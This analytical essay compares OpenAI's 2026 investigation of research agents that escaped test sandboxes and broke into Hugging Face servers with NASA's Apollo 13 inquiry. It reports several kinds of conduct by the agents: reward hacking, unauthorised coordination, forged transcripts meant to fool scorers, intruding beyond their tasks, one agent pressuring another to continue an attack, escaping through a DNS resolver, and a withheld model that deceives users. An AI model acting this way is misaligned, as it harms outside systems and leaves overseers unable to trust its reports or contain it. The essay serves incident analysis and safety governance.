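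The researchers also could not run the research model that had led the attack. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the arrangement. Their private version had contained over a hundred passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to quote only thirty.

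Wijk and colleagues reported that the cuts had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also admitted that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stood by their conclusions, some of which were awkward for OpenAI. Still, a company that can edit a report and decide whether its authors ever return has considerable influence over them.

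### The causes OpenAI named

In its summary, OpenAI blamed four patterns of behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. It also blamed the lack of safeguards around its internal tests.

Researchers call the first pattern "reward hacking", in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing it as its developers intended. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. One agent, for example, had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test, copied the original and received a high score. Cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the model.

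The agents' persistence made the cheating worse. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to use the board.

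OpenAI attributes the communication to another part of training, in which models learn to divide up work through an official collaboration tool. It believes that agents without the tool generalised from this and improvised their own channels. Once in contact, some agents dropped their own tasks for the group's. One paused after reasoning that it should not harm a real outside system. Another agent then told it to continue and gave it a six-minute deadline.

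Some of the safeguards were missing on purpose. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests because they would have hidden what the models could do. But the agents also lacked both the standing instructions that discourage harmful actions in OpenAI's products and the automatic reviewer that checks risky steps before a model takes them.

OpenAI called the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The Apollo 13 Review Board used a similar phrase, an "unusual combination of mistakes", to rule out chance, whereas OpenAI's wording suggests bad luck. The particular combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's own evidence makes the incident look less like bad luck. The cheating had been growing during training, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

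OpenAI also limited its report to technical lessons. Some of its staff had noticed the message board in May, but those who responded to a related security problem in July did not grasp its importance. The company said it was still reviewing how it handles such warnings. The Apollo Board, by contrast, had a panel on management and published that panel's findings along with the engineering findings.

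### Where the outside report disagreed

The two reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July that the agents were trying to get the test's answers, and its technical report still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task more than two days before the main attack. They had done so within hours of making contact with one another.

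According to the outside report, the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Most of the agents that joined the attack were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

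OpenAI's summary, published the same day as its technical report, comes much closer to this view. In it, OpenAI accepts that most agents already had the right flag, and that their reasoning about the scorer kept many of them working on Hugging Face. The outside explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents kept attacking after they had the answers. It also matters in practice, because securing the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

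The second disagreement is about the records. Some agents developed ways to make a transcript show a false result for a command they had run. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, in which this worked, although every case looked like a small test. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its scorers and monitors use.

Both statements could be true if the researchers worked from a different set of logs, but they believed that a scorer checking for cheating would have used transcripts like theirs. OpenAI also commented on two drafts written after the researchers had discovered the falsified results, and the finding stayed in. The outside account is more specific, and OpenAI does not explain the difference in its published answer.

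Both reports found that the agents were mainly trying to fool automatic scorers and seldom tried to evade human reviewers. The outside researchers also looked for agents that had tried to warn a person about what was happening. They found none, though between three and six agents briefly considered it.

### Who chose the investigators and what they could see

NASA and OpenAI both chose their own investigators. Cortright could order tests and take control of evidence, while the outside researchers at OpenAI had seven questions and no authority over anyone.

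OpenAI's own inquiry was closer to James McDivitt's parallel investigation in Houston than to the Board's. METR and Redwood did more than the Board's observers, because they analysed evidence themselves, but much less than the Board. In 2026, nobody outside the team that had built the system directed the whole investigation, as the Board had done for Apollo 13. OpenAI also faced nothing like NASA's hearings before Congress. Platformer noted that the company had no obligation to publish as much as it did.

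Like the outside researchers, the Apollo Board depended on the organisation it was investigating for access to evidence. Time mattered in both cases, as the Board learned of the failed switch only in its sixth week and the researchers learned of the falsified transcripts on a third visit that was not originally planned.

AI investigators had much richer evidence than NASA. The Board had to infer a fire from telemetry, while Wijk and colleagues could read an agent's stated reasons for joining the attack, and sometimes its doubts about whether it should. Those stated reasons may not fully or accurately explain the agent's behaviour.

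Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model missed a large amount of data for one early chart, and it described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies, but they could not rule them out. The Apollo Board had taken a similar risk when it let Beech and North American Rockwell run some of its tests, though the Board could send people to watch.

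The agents could also have damaged the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the company's computers to edit or delete entries. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had done so. The Apollo Board's telemetry had gaps, but the Board did not have to consider whether the equipment it was investigating had tampered with the data.

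### Whether investigators could repeat the failure

NASA's engineers never recovered the tank that failed, but an AI company can keep an exact copy of a model that failed and run it repeatedly. OpenAI kept its copy but encrypted it and restricted access to it, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This may have been a sensible security measure, but it prevented the outside researchers from testing their explanations on the model that mattered most.

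Investigators can recreate the conditions of the July incident many times, change one condition and measure how often the behaviour occurs. Running the model again would not replay the incident exactly, because a model's output varies from one run to the next and hundreds of agents were reacting to one another's messages. OpenAI and Hugging Face have also changed the systems that the agents attacked.

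After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into computers outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. This controlled comparison, similar to NASA's tests of the switches at 31 and 65 volts, is good evidence that the missing safeguards mattered. But OpenAI called some of these experiments preliminary and did not identify the tested model in its technical report.

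Rates measured on single agents could also miss what happened in July. The main message board began with one agent's request for help, and within a few hours more than fifty others were using it. A test of a few hundred isolated agents might never produce that first message, but one such message is enough to start a board in a run of tens of thousands.

### A failed switch and a learned tendency

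OpenAI's failure was partly due to faults in identifiable components. In early July, its staff discovered that agents had taken control of a shared software service, which also held the message board. The staff rebuilt the service, blocked the known route into it and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board. The original flaw explained only how the agents had first got out.

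The thermostatic switch in Apollo 13's tank had one function, and engineers could test it by itself. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together. No weight is dedicated to persistence or honesty, so engineers can't remove a faulty part and test it separately.

Developers may also want a model to have a particular tendency. The switch was plainly wrong for 65 volts, but OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and considers persistence essential for difficult work. Persistence was useful on a task that had a solution but dangerous on one that didn't. OpenAI also says that shortcuts can be either cheating or good engineering.

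OpenAI's explanation of the training causes is therefore weaker than the Board's explanation of the switch. OpenAI showed that cheating had earned rewards and became more common as training went on, as its explanation predicts. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without those rewards and see whether it behaved better, but OpenAI's report describes no such experiment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has asked for independent experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would help them study the question.

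Anthropic's incidents had a simpler technical cause. The company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic investigated this itself and found no sign that a model had deliberately tried to escape. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the oldest model kept attacking after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer research model stopped once it recognised this. The tests were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the configuration error alone cannot explain why one model stopped and the other continued.

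## What kind of event should trigger a pause

Before an investigation can begin, somebody must decide that an event is serious enough to stop for. That decision was easy for NASA in April 1970, because a spacecraft had lost its oxygen on the way to the Moon. OpenAI's staff faced the same decision several times in the summer of 2026 with weaker evidence, and twice before 19 July they let the tests continue.

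### Harm, near misses and test results

A pause can follow serious harm, such as the deaths of the three Apollo 1 astronauts. It can also follow a near miss, an incident that could have been far worse, or a test result showing that a system could do serious harm, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Actual harm is the trigger that leaves the least room for argument, but a pause then comes too late for the victims. A near miss can teach engineers almost as much. NASA learned the same things about Apollo 13's switches and wiring as it would have if the crew had died. But people have to agree on how bad a near miss might have been. That was easy for Apollo 13, which the Apollo 13 Review Board judged "nearly catastrophic". If the tank had burst after the crew had used the lunar module and cast it off, they would have had no lifeboat.

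The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. OpenAI found that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. That was real harm, but they injured nobody, and they had gained enough control to do much more damage. OpenAI treated the incident as a near miss, calling it a "warning shot".

Near misses are also easier to overlook in AI. Anthropic's break-ins, for example, went unnoticed for a long time. A company that relies on near misses to decide when to pause therefore needs good monitoring first.

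A test result gives the earliest warning. Apollo's nearest equivalent would have been a test of the thermostatic switches at 65 volts. Nobody ran one before the flight, and it would have kept the tank on the ground. Engineers can replace a switch that fails a test, but a model that does alarmingly well in a hacking test still has that ability after the pause, and many customers want it. The developer can restart only by deciding that the safeguards around the model are now good enough.

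### Stopping everything that shares a defect

Apollo 14's spacecraft had oxygen tanks of the same design as Apollo 13's. NASA could have argued for flying them anyway, because the design had a good record in space and a ban on the improvised heating would have prevented the only sequence of events known to have destroyed a tank.

The Board's findings show why that would have been a mistake. Fan motors of this design had a history of short circuits in acceptance tests, and the insulation on their windings was brittle. Wires could be scraped during assembly, and Teflon insulation pressed against a metal corner could slowly thin. A 500-volt test showed only that the insulation was holding at that moment. The Board found no evidence that assembly had damaged Apollo 13's wires, so it was describing hazards rather than causes of the accident. But every remaining tank had these hazards, and nobody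 could open a finished tank to check.

This suggests that if a failure could be serious, the operator should pause every system that contains the defect and every system that nobody can show to be free of it. The second group may be very large before anyone knows the cause, but it shrinks as investigators locate the fault.

The test is harder to apply to AI models, because they can share a defect in several ways. Exact copies of a model have the same weights, so the case for stopping them all is at least as strong as it was for the tanks. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, though it missed one little-used version until 29 July. On 25 July it also stopped training and running the models derived from the one that had led the attack.

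Models can also share a training method. OpenAI trained several new research models in May and June, while agents could already reach the improvised message board and the internet. One of these models led the attack. Any other model trained in the same conditions deserves suspicion, even if it has done nothing wrong since.

The evidence on how far such a tendency spreads is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July attack. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a third model regained administrator control of OpenAI's package server, the shared service from which agents fetched software. That model belonged to the same family as Astra but had different later training. The agents had found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, so the fault may have been in the surroundings as much as in the model, and the incident does not establish that the whole family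 was dangerous.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later experiment that counts against judging a model by its family. Staff gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment that also contained tempting targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, pursued those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. This is fairly good evidence that later training can remove the tendency, at least in conditions like the test's.

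A flaw in a test environment is the closest match to the oxygen tank, because it endangers outsiders whichever capable model is running. Anthropic was right to halt all its cyber evaluations in July, since its configuration error could have connected any model to the internet. Such flaws can extend beyond one company. OpenAI reported the weaknesses in its package server to JFrog, whose software other organisations also use. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports a similar incident at Meta, in which one of the company's models hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration error. No AI company can stop other companies' tests the way NASA could ground every Apollo spacecraft.

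OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale throughout. Customers had the same model as in the tests, but with safeguards that the tests lacked. Keeping it on sale passes the shared-defect test if the safeguards work, and OpenAI's experiments suggest they do. But OpenAI ran those experiments after the incident, so it initially kept the model on sale without that evidence.

### Why NASA flew a tank that would not empty

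NASA had a warning fifteen days before Apollo 13 launched, when oxygen tank no. 2 would not empty normally. After staff boiled the oxygen off with the heaters, managers considered replacing the shelf that held both tanks.

The Board recorded the managers' reasons for leaving the tank in place. They thought a loose fill tube explained the problem, and the crew would not need that tube in flight. They also thought that if the tube moved and short-circuited the quantity gauge, the spark would be too weak to do any other damage. Replacing the shelf that held the tank would take at least 45 hours, and workers might damage other parts of the service module while doing it. The managers decided to check whether the tank would fill, and it did on 30 March, when there was still time to replace the shelf.

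The managers' reasoning about the tube was sensible, and the Board later agreed that a displaced tube was "not particularly serious" in itself. But they misjudged the remedy. Many of the officials who reviewed the procedure did not know how long the heaters had been on, and none recognised that the heat might have caused damage.

The Board's findings support a rule against flying any part that staff have taken beyond its tested conditions until they have retested or replaced it. Nobody had used this emptying procedure before or tested the tank for those conditions. NASA could have applied the rule without foreseeing the welded switches, and the work on the shelf would have taken about two days. A broader rule that grounded the spacecraft whenever something odd happened would have kept Apollo on the ground indefinitely, because people preparing a spacecraft find many odd things.

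### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had more warnings than NASA, and over a longer period. Its technical report includes the following events:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI's staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| **12–13 May** | Left notes asking one another for a missing file; one used a leaked Hugging Face credential to look for it | No recorded response |
| **26 May** | Reached the internet through the package server; others used leaked credentials to build a relay on Hugging Face | Around this time, one team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
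| **27 June** | Scanned OpenAI's internal research network | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that they need not stop the run |
| **4–5 July** | Overloaded the package server, which they already controlled | Staff took it offline and closed the known routes; tests resumed on 7 July |
| **19 July** | Used credentials in an unusual way, setting off an alert | Staff began shutting the tests down |

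OpenAI explained that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. One team had noticed it in May, and on 27 June OpenAI's security responders worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The people who decided a week later that testing could resume still did not know this. On Apollo 13, too, some people knew about the long heating, but it did not figure in the decision to launch.

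Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with this part of the report. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary, published the same day, it changed "could" to "should".

OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been useful, but one of OpenAI's own teams had seen forbidden internet access about six weeks before the breach. In May, at least, its staff had noticed the problem but had no clear rule for what to do next.

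The triggers now being drafted include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another organisation's security controls. Agents had done the first two by 26 May, and their use of leaked Hugging Face credentials came close to the third. None of these triggers requires staff to know why the agents are misbehaving or to predict what they will do next.

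### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI already had a written rule for dangerous capability. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, and the finding came from tests and expert judgement.

A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

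- It can find flaws unknown to the software's makers, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems, and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defined the Critical level and the required response. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI had to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also needed adequate safeguards during development, even if it never meant to release the model. If a model reached only "High", the level below, OpenAI could continue development with appropriate security controls but had to add safeguards against misuse before release.

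OpenAI had not yet decided what a Critical standard would be. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it expected to update it again before any model reached that level. A commentary on the revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, observed that the company had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. This was still unresolved when Astra arrived. On 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds.

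OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also required monitoring of every use in which Astra acted as an agent. Two fair readings of the text support this response. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that the model has reached the level, and the condition for a halt arguably ended once OpenAI had specified stricter controls. But a reader in 2025 would have expected development to stop while the company worked out the standard, and in August some development continued while OpenAI was still defining the controls.

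OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed only that summer in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI had restarted its largest RL run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

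The capability trigger and the incident applied to different models. Astra reached the Critical threshold without attacking anyone. The Hugging Face incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, and OpenAI had designated no model Critical before Astra. A company that paused only for Critical capability would therefore have had no reason to stop in July, while one that waited for an incident would have continued with Astra.

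### What companies must report by law

Governments have so far defined incidents mainly so that companies will report them. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, in a version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. Both use the term "critical safety incident" and define it in nearly the same way. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out the four kinds:

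- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last kind excludes deception that a developer deliberately elicits in a test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) covers this exclusion for New York.

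In the European Union, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report "serious incidents" since August 2025. The AI Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds specific deadlines and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

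| | In force | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | 1 January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| **EU AI Act and code of practice** | Duties from August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

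When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as its length. In a bill analysis, the California State Assembly describes SB 53's deadline as 15 days from the incident, but in the legal text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the 15 days run from discovery. OpenAI's models began breaking into Hugging Face on 10 July, and the company linked the break-in to its models on 20 July. A report would have been due on 25 July if the 15 days ran from the incident, and on 4 August if they ran from discovery.

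It is doubtful whether the break-in counted under SB 53. The agents injured nobody, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion. The best argument for reporting it is that agents falsified some records. But they were mainly trying to fool automatic scorers, and lawyers could dispute whether this materially raised the risk of catastrophe. California keeps these reports out of public records, so outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed one. The EU code fits the break-in better because it covers cyberattacks without requiring an injury. But it is less clear whether the code applies to the research model, since the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market and OpenAI never meant to release this one.

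The two state definitions cover near misses poorly. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophe, and only deception can count before serious harm occurs. A rule that required death or injury would not have covered Apollo 13.

The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 went further. Under it, a model acting on its own initiative could be a reportable incident if this showed an increased risk of severe harm. It also barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that text and replaced it with rules much closer to California's.

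None of these reporting duties requires a company to stop anything. A report under SB 53 must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A company could file that report and keep the model running. In 1970, by contrast, NASA made its decisions on Apollo 14 depend on the investigators' findings.

State law gives some force to a company's own stopping rule. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation if a developer doesn't follow its framework. Because a clear promise to halt creates a legal risk that a vague one does not, companies have a reason to write vaguer promises.

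### Fixed triggers and judgement

The main argument for fixed triggers is that judgement failed in both cases. The NASA managers who kept the tank and the OpenAI responders who let the run continue on 27 June were looking at real problems, but they had a plausible explanation for what they saw and work to finish.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alert is false when its monitoring raises one of the most severe kind. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The alert on 27 June was genuine, so the responders would have had to stop the run under this rule if OpenAI had classed a network scan among its most severe alerts. Deciding which alerts belong in that class still requires judgement.

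False alarms are the main drawback. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless agent in 10,000, a run of 50,000 agents would produce about five false alarms. OpenAI has warned customers that Astra's safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work, but gave no figure for how often. Staff who see false alarms every day may start to dismiss real ones.

The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on how much the alarm stops. Halting one test run unnecessarily wastes some hours of computing, while halting all training could waste weeks. Automatic triggers therefore make most sense for narrow pauses, with people deciding whether to extend them to everything that might share the defect. OpenAI's 30-minute rule fits this pattern because it applies to the activity that raised the alert.

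Another problem with fixed triggers for whole models is that the companies that write them can change them. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

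The argument about rivals has some force when the trigger is a capability that other companies will soon have, but it is much weaker after an incident. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers reduces that danger by stopping the agents, whatever its competitors do.

Any trigger that depends on discovering an incident gives companies a reason not to look for one. Anthropic found its three incidents because it chose to search its old test records, and a company that hadn't searched would have found no reason to pause. The reporting laws do little about this. New York's 72-hour deadline starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to put off reporting by delaying a formal conclusion, but a developer that never checks its records may never know enough to start the 72 hours.

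The wording OpenAI used for Astra suggests a partial answer, which is to pause when a company "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous. Under that standard, a company could not avoid a pause by leaving a model untested, because without tests it cannot rule out danger. OpenAI, however, applied the standard only after its tests had given it reason to worry.

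## What stops during a pause and what carries on

People who decide to pause also have to choose what to stop. In 1970, NASA stopped flying crews and carried on with almost everything else.

### What NASA kept running

During the grounding, contractors kept building spacecraft, engineers kept testing components, NASA kept launching satellites, and Alan Shepard, Stuart Roosa and Edgar Mitchell kept training for Apollo 14. None of this work put an astronaut in space with one of the suspect oxygen tanks.

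NASA had no other Apollo spacecraft in use when Apollo 13's oxygen tank failed, so it had no other crew to bring home and no service to interrupt. Instruments that the Apollo 12 crew had left on the Moon kept sending data, but they did not depend on such tanks.

Stopping only the flights made sense because most of the danger was in flight. Ground tests were risky too, as the Apollo 1 fire had shown, but engineers could burn a full-sized tank in Houston without endangering the public, and they needed such tests to explain the accident. OpenAI's models, however, broke into Hugging Face during a test. If OpenAI had copied NASA literally, by halting releases but continuing to test, it would have left its most dangerous activity running.

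### Which AI activities stopped

An AI company can stop at least six activities separately. The three main pauses of summer and autumn 2026 covered different combinations of them:

| Activity | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, July–August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining** | No stop announced | No stop announced | Unclear |
| **RL** | Latest models meant for release, for two weeks; largest planned run for longer | Higher-risk environments only | Most capable models |
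| **Testing** | Runs involved in the break-in; other runs with code or internet tools | All cyber evaluations | Most capable models |
| **Internal use** | Research runs with code or internet tools | No stop announced | Most capable models, at least when using tools |
| **New releases** | Astra delayed | No stop announced | GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, for separate reasons |
| **Models serving customers** | Continued | Continued | Continued |

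Pretraining is the hardest activity to classify as stopping or continuing. OpenAI's September announcement referred to all training of its most capable models, which should include pretraining, but KSL's report of the restart mentions only RL and internal use. It is reasonable to let pretraining continue, since a model that is only predicting data cannot break into anything. But pretraining produces the models that companies later put through RL, so if it continues during a pause, the company may restart RL with a more capable model than the one that caused the incident.

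In July, OpenAI's first criterion for what to pause was what a model could access. A model that answers questions without running code or using the internet has few ways to attack a server, so OpenAI could continue work on such models. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) concluded that this was far from a development freeze, because work on products, most deployment and most research continued.

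As work resumed, OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to its more secure systems first. Alignment research aims to make models behave as their developers intend. The order also mattered because some of this research requires running the models that a pause is meant to restrain. If OpenAI had stopped all use of its frontier models until it understood them better, it would have stopped much of the research that could provide that understanding.

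Internal use raises a similar problem, because AI companies use their models to write software and find security flaws. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. Stopping internal use could therefore slow the repairs, whereas NASA's engineers could fix the Apollo spacecraft without flying any of them.

The September pause covered more because the fault was in shared equipment. The agent behind the 20 September incident got out by using a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, to send queries to a public chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI blamed a gap in its network restrictions. Any capable model behind the same restrictions might have found the same route, so OpenAI was right to stop more than the one run.

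OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had stopped inference with tools during that pause, but Micah Carroll, who leads part of its preparedness work, wrote that "all inference" for its most capable models had stopped. Taken literally, that would include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released to customers three weeks earlier. OpenAI's customer products kept running, so Carroll must have meant models inside the company. It remains unclear whether staff could still query those models without tools.

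Outsiders can rarely check such details. Anyone could see in 1970 that no crew had launched, but people outside OpenAI can't see whether an RL run has stopped. eWeek quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying it is "always hard to tell from the outside" whether a company is sincere about pausing. Releases are easier to check because customers know whether they have the model.

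### How OpenAI delayed and then released Astra

A company can hold back a release entirely or give the model to a few users first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and offering some models to selected partners first, but that neither was stopping.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August to add safety testing, then released the model on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers.

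OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing the slowdown, though that may not have been the length of the delay, because the original release date was never clear. The model still had the abilities that had caused concern, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI had instead strengthened the protection around it.

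### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second training pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor. The model had done badly in OpenAI's own tests, and no incident caused the decision.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on why the company cancelled the launch. Jain said that the model had improved in some respects, including "laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and what it was authorised to do, or for how it told users about the work it had done.

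Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI saw high levels of deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, and that the model would go beyond a request without checking back with the user. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that both faults were worse than in GPT-6 Astra.

The two faults are more dangerous together. A user can restore wrongly deleted files if the agent admits the mistake, but if it reports that everything went to plan, the user may not find out until the backups are gone. The combination also resembles the July break-in, in which agents went beyond their task and some falsified the results of their commands. However, OpenAI did not say that the withheld model had harmed anyone, and the public statements give no rates for either fault.

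Three outside experts welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but they drew different lessons from it:

- Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might leave the underlying problem in place.
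- Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought that slowing down was the wrong goal and that governments should set enforceable limits.
- Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

Baronchelli's comparison with brakes is fair for a known fault in a product nobody has bought yet. But brakes have published standards, and OpenAI had not said exactly what its "bar" was. Baronchelli acknowledged that outsiders could not tell how likely this model was to cause harm.

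Baronchelli also recommended slowing deployment while continuing research, which is close to what NASA did. This approach suits a model that might mislead customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in research. Baronchelli also found that tests of single agents cannot always predict how a group will behave, which suggests why research needs limits too.

### What became of the withheld model

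News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or cancelled it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* suggested a delay, while Reuters described the October launch as abandoned. Later events look more like a cancellation of that version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor.

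OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Astra as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects. The model arrived 50 days after customers learned they would not get GPT-6.1 Astra. It is not clear whether OpenAI repaired the withheld model and renamed it or trained the replacement separately. The difference matters for judging whether the fault is gone, because a repaired model may keep some of the original's tendencies.

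The hold applied to only one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published nine days after the decision, gave safety results for updated versions of two smaller models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 26 October and covered GPT-6.1 Terra, which shares a version number with the withheld model. GPT-6.1 Sol was also on sale before the November launch, since Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares its prices with those of GPT-6.2 Sol.

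Models that share a version number do not necessarily share a defect. OpenAI tested, among other things, whether Terra obeyed warnings, avoided deceiving users and left tempting targets alone while working on hard ExploitGym tasks. Testing each related model for the fault that stopped Astra is the right approach if the tests can detect it.

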